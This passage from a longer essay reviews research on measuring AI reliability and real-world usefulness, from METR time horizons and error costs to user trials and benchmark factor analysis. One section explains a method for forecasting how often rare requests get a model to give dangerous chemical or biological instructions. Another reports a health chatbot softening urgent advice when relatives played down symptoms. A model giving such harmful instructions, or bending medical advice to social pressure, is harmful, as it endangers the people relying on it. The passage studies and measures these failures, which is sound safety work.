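The success rate you need also affects how long a task you can hand over. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reports that on METR's original set of tasks, the model's time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Somebody who needs the model to succeed 80% of the time should therefore consider tasks much shorter than the nearly five hours in the headline.

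Both numbers come from the same fitted curve. If h is the 50% horizon and b the curve's steepness, the horizon at success rate p is

h(p) = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

At 80%, the bracketed term is 1/4. The two horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 imply that b is about 0.58, a gentle slope. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at about seven seconds, but an estimate so far along the curve is unreliable. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

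Even the 80% horizon depends heavily on the choice of curve. METR (2026) explains that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, where the standard curve predicts almost certain success. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which tends to raise the 50% horizon and lower the 80% one. Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. When METR treated every attempt at a task under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over 2 hours. The original 80% horizon must therefore have been a little over an hour, so the ratio between the two horizons fell from roughly eleven to roughly four.

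Claude Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, while its 80% horizon was about the same as those of older models. The apparent lack of progress at 80% may have been mostly noise, rather than evidence that models were learning to do longer tasks without becoming more dependable. METR tested how well different curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and giving every model the same slope predicted them best. With a common slope, the ratio between the two horizons is the same for all models, so the model with the longest 50% horizon also has the longest 80% horizon.

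Nguyen and Fithian's refitted curve gives another reason for caution. Difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a small change in a model's success rate could move an 80% horizon in that range by many minutes.

Records of real work would avoid some of these problems. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on OpenAI's internal use of AI to argue that the 80% horizon on this work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. However, people may give models messier tasks as the models improve, which would make progress look slower than it is.

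### The cost of errors

A success rate counts a misspelt name and a deleted database as one failure each. To compare them, you need the expected loss per task:

L = Σ qⱼ · cⱼ

where qⱼ is the chance of error j and cⱼ is its cost. Suppose two models each make 50 mistakes in 1,000 expense reports. All of the first model's mistakes cost $10 to put right, so the total is $500. The second makes 49 such mistakes and approves one fraudulent claim for $20,000, for a total of $20,490. Both models score 95%.

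Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately because an average could hide a model that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. On tau-bench, the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount. The newest models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare. But the severity scale gives 0.25 to a minor violation and 1 to a serious one, so a serious violation counts only four times as much as a minor one. A company should weight violations by its own costs, which may differ by a factor of thousands.

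Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, measured the size of a model's errors over repeated attempts at one job. They used a 2016 statistics competition in which teams with PhD-level expertise each wrote one script to analyse 7,700 datasets without seeing the data. Each script had to estimate the effect of a treatment, such as a medicine, on the people who received it. The organisers knew the right answers because they had generated the outcomes.

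The researchers gave the competition's instructions to ChatGPT Codex 5.2 twenty times and ran each script it wrote. Three scripts didn't run. Five others made extreme errors, with typical sizes of about 3, 1,160, 2,573, 112 billion and 219 billion standard deviations of the outcome, a scale on which 0.8 is a large effect.

These figures are root mean squared errors, which give large mistakes extra weight. An error of ten trillion on a single dataset would produce a figure of about 114 billion, even if the script got the other 7,699 right. A figure in the billions therefore doesn't show how often a script failed.

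The choice of method explains much of the difference between scripts. Eight used an existing software package, and their estimates were about as accurate as the middling human entries. The other nine that ran tried to write a different method from scratch, and they produced all five extreme errors. A company could probably avoid many of these failures by telling the model to use the package, though somebody would first have to know which one.

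The experiment is good evidence that one prompt to this model could produce anything from a usable script to nonsense. Eight of the 20 scripts either failed to run or made extreme errors, which gives a 95% interval of about 19% to 64% for the failure rate. The experiment is weaker evidence that people are more consistent, because the human results came from entries that teams had chosen to submit. A team could test a script on made-up data and discard it if it failed, whereas Perrett and colleagues report no test runs by the model. They also compare differences between human teams with differences between attempts by one model. It would have been a closer comparison to have the same team start again several times.

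The largest errors might do the least harm in practice. A script that doesn't run wastes only a few minutes, and any statistician would notice an effect of 219 billion standard deviations. The 95% intervals from the eight better scripts contained the true effect less than 95% of the time. This fault is easier to miss, and it would lead a reader to trust the estimates too much.

### Failures that a test is too small to find

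Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size will probably contain none. Suppose a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure. To find the highest failure rate f that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the chance of 1,000 successes to 5%:

(1 − f)^1000 = 0.05

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a model fails no more than once in a million uses would therefore take about three million trials without a failure.

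The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and have the same mix of requests as real use. Running 100 prompts ten times each doesn't meet these conditions. If one request in 200 is of a kind that always makes the model fail, there is about a 61% chance that none of the 100 prompts is of that kind, and repeating them won't reveal the failure.

Scale matters most when a single failure would be serious. If a model gives out dangerous instructions once in 100,000 requests, a test of 1,000 requests will miss this 99% of the time. In a service that handles a million such requests, it will happen about ten times on average.

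### Forecasting rare behaviour

A trial normally records only whether the model failed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from each request by measuring how close the model came to failing. Its measure is the request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that the request produces the unwanted behaviour. A model that almost always refuses a request may still have a one-in-10,000 chance of answering it.

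Their method works as follows:

1. Take a sample of, say, 1,000 requests and estimate the elicitation probability p of each one. You can do this by sampling many answers, or by calculating the model's probability of writing a particular harmful sentence.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, log(share of requests with a score at least this high) = aψ + b.
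4. Extend the line to find the score that only one request in n would reach, where n is the number of requests expected in use, and turn it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the highest flood in a century from a few decades of records. The line implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose the elicitation probability is one in a million for the riskiest request in 100 and one in 10,000 for the riskiest in 1,000. The power of ten goes from −6 to −4, so the factor is 2/3. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000 and about one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

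Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one answer out of n goes wrong:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

This can be high even if no single request is likely to succeed, because small chances add up.

To test the forecasts, they had a model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The models tested were two versions of Claude from 2024 and the base models they were built on. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average miss was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores missed by a factor of about 250 on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared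 with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

Most of these tests used the probability of one particular sentence, though a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked each for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest request would work more than half the time.

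Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way to estimate very small elicitation probabilities by searching the model's internal activity for rare cases. It suggests that these estimates could be used in the forecasts.

The forecasts also assume that the ten highest scores already follow the pattern of the extreme cases, and a different sample could produce a different line. Somebody must have thought of the behaviour in advance and have a way to recognise it. The researchers never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond their samples. They think the method could extend to billions of requests, but nobody has checked it at that scale.

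The assumption most likely to fail is that real requests come from the same mix as test requests. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test sample from past usage or a small public trial. But attackers change their requests when the model refuses, and ordinary users try new things once they learn what it can do.

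## What changes when people use the system

Users respond to what a model writes, so a test can contain the same requests that users make and still miss much of what happens in use. A person may forget to mention a symptom, misread a good answer, trust a bad one, or spot a mistake and have it fixed. People also choose when to ask the model and when to do the job themselves.

A simple formula shows why a person can do better or worse than the model alone:

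U = m · a + (1 − m) · r

Here m is the chance that the model gives the right answer during the conversation, a is the chance that the user ends up with the right answer if the model gave it, and r is the chance that the user ends up with the right answer if the model didn't give it.

A hypothetical model scores 90% on complete, well-written questions, but its accuracy might fall to 70% when users leave out details. If those users keep 80% of the right answers and correct 30% of the wrong ones, their success rate is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65%. An expert who supplies every detail, keeps 98% of the right answers and corrects 60% of the wrong ones reaches 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% ≈ 94%. Most experiments measure only the combined effect of what users leave out of their requests and what they do with the answers.

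Many buyers also want to know whether people do better with the system than without it. The *uplift*, U − H, measures this, where H is people's success rate on their own. A model with a large gap can still have a positive uplift if people do worse alone.

### Medical advice for the public

Bean and others at Oxford measured both the gap and the uplift in a randomised trial, which is separate from the review of 445 benchmarks. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) describes the result. In the trial, 1,298 members of the public worked on medical scenarios, some with the help of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ and some with no AI. When given the scenarios directly, the models identified the relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who used the same models identified it less than 34.5% of the time, a gap of more than 60 percentage points. They did no better than the control group,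 so the trial found no uplift.

The models often named the right condition partway through the conversation, but they failed to ask for a missing detail, or the participant left the condition out of the final decision. The formula gives a rough estimate of how often participants dropped a condition the model had named. If the models named the right condition in 70% of conversations, participants kept it in fewer than half of those, because 0.345 / 0.7 is about 49%.

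*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical benchmarks skip a stage of the work because they use cases that someone has already organized. A benchmark question might describe a 58-year-old man with two hours of chest pain that spreads to his left arm. The man might write only that his chest feels tight and ask whether it could be something he ate. A doctor would ask him questions to get the fuller description, but a model doesn't need to if the benchmark supplies it.

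Using another language model to play the patient would be much cheaper, but the test could miss the two failures that the trial found. A simulated patient usually has the whole case in its prompt, so it can report details that a real person wouldn't think to mention. It's also unlikely to overlook a diagnosis in a long reply or to doubt it because a relative disagrees. The test can therefore give high values for both m and a.

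All three models in the trial date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. A later evaluation of ChatGPT Health, the version of OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, suggests that some of the problem remains. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* reports that in more than half of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended seeing somebody within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice was more likely to change when family or friends played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7, 95% interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most changes were towards less urgent care. If the advice would otherwise have changed in 10% of cases, that odds ratio would raise the figure to about 57%. The evaluation didn't compare people with and without the product, so it can't replace a new trial.

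### Trusting a wrong answer

People can also follow a model too closely. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions each made 16 paired decisions. The researchers didn't warn them that some of the model's answers or citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

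Both can happen at once because the model is usually right. It answered 86.4% of the questions in the study's pool correctly. Suppose a doctor working alone gets 70% of such questions right, whether or not the model would. With the model's help, she gets 98% right when the model is right but only 20% when it is wrong. Her overall accuracy rises from 70% to about 87%, even though she does worse on the questions the model gets wrong. A hospital would see fewer mistakes in total, but a second doctor who consulted the same model would be less likely to catch the ones that remain.

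Patients may find it even harder to tell good answers from bad ones. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors saw clear differences in quality between medical answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three favourably and about equally. The ChatGPT answers that doctors rated as more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. These findings are tentative because there were so few raters, but they are a reason not to choose a medical assistant by patient satisfaction alone.

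### Developers who felt faster and were slower

Experts can misjudge whether a tool is helping them, even in their own field. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's first randomised trial with software developers. The 16 developers listed real tasks from large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to either allow or forbid AI use. The developers completed 246 tasks, averaging two hours each, and earned $150 an hour.

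When they could use AI, developers were free to pick any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

and used the developers' forecasts for each task to adjust for difficulty. The developers, and outside experts whom the researchers consulted, expected AI to save a lot of time:

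| Estimate | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, but the developer would have guessed 80 afterwards. The 95% interval for the measured increase in time is 2% to 39%.

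These times include the changes that reviewers asked for, so the developers had to meet their projects' usual standards, which are higher than passing automatic tests. METR's study of maintainers showed that about half of the AI patches that pass such tests aren't good enough to merge.

The developers could have ignored the AI whenever it was a hindrance, but they were still slower on average, which suggests they often used it when it slowed them down. Their estimates afterwards suggest they didn't notice. With the help of 143 hours of labelled screen recordings, Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, including the projects' size and strict standards, and found evidence that five contributed.

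The result applies to developers who knew their code extremely well, where an assistant has the least to add. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before, though the researchers trained them in the basics. The developers also timed themselves, but a general habit of underestimating wouldn't by itself create the difference, because the trial compares reported times for two random groups of tasks. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI is useless in other settings or that later models wouldn't help in this one.

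### Why the follow-up is hard to interpret

Starting in August 2025, METR (2026) repeated the experiment with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. The developers submitted more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. AI reduced the time tasks took by an estimated 18% for the returning developers, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. For the new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase. Both estimates suggest that AI saved time, but both intervals include zero.

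METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but it calls the new data an unreliable signal of how much. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

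In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI makes no difference to six and halves the time for the other four, so the true change is from 100 hours to 80, or −20%. If the developer withholds from the experiment three of the four tasks on which AI helps, the remaining seven go from 70 hours to 65, and the estimated change is only −7%.

METR judged the other problems less severe. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they were assigned to do it without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the slowest, the average time without AI is too low, and AI appears to save less time than it did. Developers who ran an agent in the background while they did something else found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to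 work without AI.

METR therefore regards its estimates as a likely lower bound. The withholding seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which would limit the bias, but the people missing from the data are the most enthusiastic users. The same problem will affect any trial that asks people to give up a tool they depend on, and it will get worse as the tools improve.

A survey avoids this problem but relies on people's own estimates. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had affected their work. The median answer was that it made them three times as fast. Their median estimates of the value they produced were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the wording of the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for jobs they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. A researcher might build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week,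 but if the project hardly needed one, the time saved is worth little.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when AI was slowing down the developers in METR's first trial, who believed it was speeding them up. METR examined the seven people who reported gains of ten times or more. It could see public results of the work for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, and they may have been unusually keen on AI.

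### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work is done by hand, and a model's advice may be of little use to someone who can't tell when an experiment is going wrong. Models had outperformed experts on written tests of knowledge about laboratory work that could be misused. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models help beginners carry out such work.

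The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before being randomly assigned to one of two groups. The 76 people in the first group could use the internet but no language models. The 77 in the second could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

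Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks. These numbers are so small that the success rate with models could have been anywhere from about a quarter of the other group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but the tasks were much harder than they expected. At the success rates they saw, the study would have found a statistically significant effect only about 36% of the time, even if using a model doubled the odds of success.

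The partial results are more favourable to the models. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was significant when the analysis included all participants. It also tended to get further through the steps of each task. After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

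Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with models came to think the models helped them less, while participants without them came to think models would have helped more. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Watching somebody do a procedure may teach skills that are hard to pick up from text.

Hong and colleagues suggest two explanations for the difference from the written tests. Experts wrote the test questions in technical language, while novices may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer, which lowers both m and r in the formula. Participants may also not have used the models effectively. For example, two in five never uploaded a picture. On the one task with enough successes to check, participants who used the models more were not clearly more successful, but those who were struggling may have asked for more help, so this doesn't show that extra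 use was useless.

For someone assessing dangerous capabilities, the upper end of the interval matters more than the estimate of 1.4. Hong and colleagues say their result shouldn't serve as a worst-case estimate, because newer models, better software and more practised users could raise it. But the trial also left out parts of the real work, such as obtaining materials, which might make success harder.

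### From more code to more software

Even if AI makes each person faster, the organisation may not produce much more, because other people still have to review, combine and release the work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026. It compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers from the same week a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have been using AI privately.

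The table shows the estimated effect of adopting three kinds of tool together: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

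Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern as a series of human bottlenecks. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How well one can replace the other depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which they estimate at 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human effort, as a left shoe is without a right one. For a single stage with equal weights, which are chosen here for illustration, 0.25 gives

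Y = (½ · A⁻³ + ½ · H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the code coming in, H is now the human effort at that stage, and Y is the output, all starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, Y rises to only 1.21. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it to no more than 1.26.

They then looked at four places where people download software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, though by very different amounts in each store. But total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of them, and a smaller share of the apps attracted even a modest number of users. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need time to discover them, but the data don't show which.

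The tools weren't assigned at random, and developers may adopt one just as they begin a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched people on their recent activity and found no sign that adopters were already speeding up beforehand, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A count of releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains, so if releases now include more features, the 1.3 understates the gain. The data also omit software that companies build for internal use, where much of the benefit could be.

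### A company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines one company, whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main estimates are based on the 564 developers who had been active for at least three months.

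Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effect of anything else that changed at the company in that time. When He and colleagues compared each developer with coworkers in the same month, they associated AI with 1.46 times as many pull requests. Output rose by about 12% when a developer began using AI, and most of the gain came as the developer used it more. The researchers are less sure about the gain from heavier use, because productive people may use AI more. Two stricter methods gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these methods tend to understate an effect that grows over time.

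A target like this gives people a reason to split one change into several small ones, but He and colleagues found that the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Longer working hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The effect was 44% in code collections created since 2022, but only 12% and not statistically significant in older ones. This fits with the slowdown that Becker and colleagues found in large, mature projects.

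The company's total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them rose by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to read. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%.

The merge rate changed little, but that is weak evidence of quality when reviewing has become lighter. Developers also didn't have to undo a larger share of changes after merging, which is somewhat more reassuring. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't suddenly collapse, but their measures would miss many defects and any gradual decline in how easy the code is to maintain.

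The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases, so He and colleagues treat its gains as closer to an upper bound than to an industry average. Spending on Claude Code, the main tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

### Measuring what users can achieve

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, propose to evaluate AI systems by how much they change what people can achieve, which they call *utility*:

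utility = capability after using the system − capability before

Capability here means the user's capability, described by several measures, such as the quality of their decisions, what they remember later and how well they work with others. Mondal and Bhardwaj want testers to report these measures separately for each kind of user, because an average can hide harm to one group. In their invented example, a company is considering a coding assistant with a benchmark score of 89%. The assistant helps senior engineers (+0.4), but holds back junior ones (−0.3) and makes security reviews worse (−0.5).

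The measured effect depends heavily on whether "before" means the person's ability before they ever used the system or the ability they would have had at the later date without using it. Suppose a junior engineer scores 50 on a test of unaided skill, and 70 after a year with the assistant. The first definition gives a utility of +20. But if similar engineers who worked without the assistant reached 80, the second gives -10. A before-and-after comparison includes everything people would have learned anyway, so measuring lasting effects usually requires a comparison group. The Oxford trial needed its control group for a similar reason, to show that immediate help left participants no better off.

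Mondal and Bhardwaj support their proposal with 28 cases in which systems that scored well disappointed in use. Several of these systems are not language models, such as IBM's Watson and COMPAS, a risk score that courts used in sentencing. Another is the Epic Sepsis Model, hospital software that missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alarms for 18% of patients. These are fair examples of scores that misled people, but they don't show how large the gap is for a chatbot. The Epic model's missed cases also have little to do with how people used it, because the software itself failed to detect the disease. Because the paper presents all 28 cases as showing the problem, we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs.

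The most obvious objection to measuring people for months is that it is expensive and takes far longer than running a benchmark. Mondal and Bhardwaj answer that failures in use are expensive too, and a later section considers when a field trial is worth the money. They also suggest simulating users to get results in days. They acknowledge that a language model playing a user may have the same blind spots as the system under test, so they would first check the simulator against data from real deployments and never approve a system on simulated results alone. That check would have to be repeated as people change how they use AI, and with the repeated checks the simulator may no longer be much cheaper than asking people directly.

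The right measure depends on the deployment, and it isn't always utility. If a bank's AI agent handles refunds without an employee, the bank mainly needs to know how many refunds the agent gets right. When engineers use a coding assistant, their unaided skill matters more, because somebody has to be able to tell when the assistant's code is wrong.

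## How far scores predict other scores and real outcomes

Trials with users take months, so nobody can run one for every new model. Benchmark scores are usually available on the day of release, and there is good evidence that a score predicts performance on more than the benchmark's own tasks. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared twelve benchmarks, ranging from graduate-level science questions to customer service at a simulated bank, using results for 96 configurations, each a model at one reasoning setting. Configurations that ranked high on one benchmark tended to rank high on all the others. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, where 1 means they ranked the configurations in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated.

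If the same is true of work outside the tests, a company could learn a lot from a model's general level, even if no benchmark resembles its work.

### How factor analysis works

Suppose a school tests its pupils in algebra, geometry, French and German. If pupils who are good at algebra tend to be good at geometry, and those who are good at French tend to be good at German, but mathematics marks are unrelated to language marks, two underlying abilities would explain the results. If all four marks rise and fall together, one ability would be enough. Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden variables, called *factors*, that would produce the correlations between the scores:

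score on test i = Lᵢ₁f₁ + Lᵢ₂f₂ + … + Lᵢₖfₖ + eᵢ

Here f₁ to fₖ are a model's values on the k factors. Each L, called a *loading*, is how strongly the test depends on the corresponding factor, and eᵢ is the part of the score specific to that test, such as the effect of an awkward answer format. If there is one factor and the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should therefore correlate at 0.72.

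Researchers name a factor after seeing which tests load on it, and they must also decide how many factors to keep. Under one common rule, *parallel analysis*, they keep a factor only if it explains more of the variation in scores than a factor drawn from random numbers would. In Zhu's data, the strengths of the possible factors add up to 12, the number of benchmarks. The first factor had a strength of 9.53, above the threshold of 1.79 from random data. The second had a strength of 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57, so the rule keeps only the first. Other rules can keep more. Zhu cites earlier studies that found three factors in the results of 29 models and eight in the results of 60, and points out that the number depends on the rule as much as on the data.

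### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which assumes from the start that one number can describe a model. The method estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each benchmark is, both on the same scale:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

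The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as their tests overlap. In an invented example, model A scores 90% on an easy test and 50% on a hard one. Model B has taken only the hard test and scores 70%. If α is 1 for both tests, the tests differ in difficulty by 2.2 units, and B is about 0.85 units more capable than A. B should score about 95% on the easy test. The same method can compare a new model with one from years ago, even though the old tests are now too easy and the old model would have scored zero on the new ones.

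Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained 81% of the variation on average. The fit used these same scores, so the 81% measures how well one number summarises them but not how well it would predict new scores.

They also tried to predict METR's time horizons, the length of task that a model completes half the time. They fitted the relationship on about 60% of the models and checked it on the rest. The capability number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. SWE-bench Verified did worse than guessing the average horizon, although both it and METR's collection contain software tasks. The figures for single benchmarks are rough, because some shared only a handful of models with METR's data. Still, combining many tests seems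 to predict another test better than picking the one that looks most similar.

A single general index doesn't capture some real differences between developers' models. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, and several did worse on GeoBench, which tests understanding of images. Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Burnham analysed essentially the same data and found a second dimension that he called "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. A firm that relied on the index to choose a model for reading photographs of damaged goods could therefore choose badly.

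### Model size and the general factor

A general factor could just reflect the size of the models. *Scaling laws* predict performance from size, usually measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Ryan Kearns fitted such curves to 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a benchmark whose tasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. Size alone explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the task.

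Kearns objects to two existing ways of going beyond model size. Plain factor analysis leaves size out, so its largest factor may just reflect size. Ruan and colleagues (2024) predict scores from capabilities that they extract with principal component analysis, which is related to factor analysis but has no error term e. As a result, a test's quirks can end up in the estimate of a model's capabilities. Kearns thinks this makes the estimates less useful for new tests, and that the largest component is again mostly size.

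His combined model keeps the error term and lets size influence each capability:

f = w · log(n) + u

Here n is the number of parameters, w is how much the capability grows with size, and u is the part that size doesn't explain. Scores rise with the capabilities along an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing and levels off near 100%.

Kearns fitted both kinds of factor model to results for 4,395 open models. In the plain version, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation shared across tasks. In the combined version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the general factor in earlier studies is best explained as a stand-in for model size.

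Kearns's own results don't support that conclusion. When he used the S-shaped curve but left size out, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as in the combined version. So changing the curve broke up the dominant factor, and adding size made hardly any difference. The average correlation between tasks is simpler and more informative. It fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when he removed the effect of size from each task, so size explains some of the agreement between tests but leaves much of it unexplained.

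To see how well the combined model predicts unseen tests, Kearns did the following for each of the 19 tasks:

1. He hid the task and estimated every model's capabilities from the other 18.
2. He used the 80% of models with the lowest scores on the hidden task to learn how it depends on those capabilities.
3. He predicted the scores of the top 20%.

This is close to a forecaster's task, which is to predict the scores of models better than any seen so far. The average squared error, on a transformed scale, was 1.16 for the combined model, 1.47 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.56 for size alone. Both capability methods were more accurate than size alone on every task, which is good evidence that scores on some tasks help predict scores on others.

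The combined model's advantage over its closest rival was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and chance alone would produce at least 12 wins about 18% of the time. One task, working out when someone could have been somewhere, accounted for about 70% of the total advantage. The "unseen" tasks were also less unfamiliar than they sound, because all 19 are multiple-choice and come from the same collection.

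### Do tests of paid work measure something different?

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to resemble paid or practical work. They are GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional assignments; Terminal-Bench, in which agents use a command line; and two tests with simulated customers. Zhu calls these the economic benchmarks and asks whether they measure anything a general index doesn't.

One way to test whether the economic benchmarks are separate is to see whether they form a factor of their own. Newer models tend to be better at everything, so Zhu first removed the effect of release date and then applied parallel analysis. The analysis still kept only one factor, so by the rule Zhu had chosen in advance, the economic benchmarks were not separate.

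Zhu also extracted three factors, and all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one. Calling it an economic factor would be misleading, because a general knowledge test also loaded mainly on it, at 0.69, while the two tests with simulated customers had loadings of only 0.54 and 0.50.

The other way is to predict scores on one economic benchmark from scores on the other eleven. Zhu trained each method on four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest, repeating this until every configuration had been in the test group. The table shows the results for the economic benchmarks, using the best-fitting method for each set of predictors.

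| Predictors | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 46% |
| Average score on the other benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other benchmarks | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 80% |

The three factors predicted better than the simple average, reducing squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error the average left. The average is the baseline because the first factor alone explained only 11% and would have been too weak a comparison.

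The economic benchmarks don't form a separate factor, yet several factors predict them better than one index does. Both can be true because, with 96 configurations, a second factor has to be fairly strong to pass parallel analysis, while a small but consistent improvement in prediction can be statistically clear.

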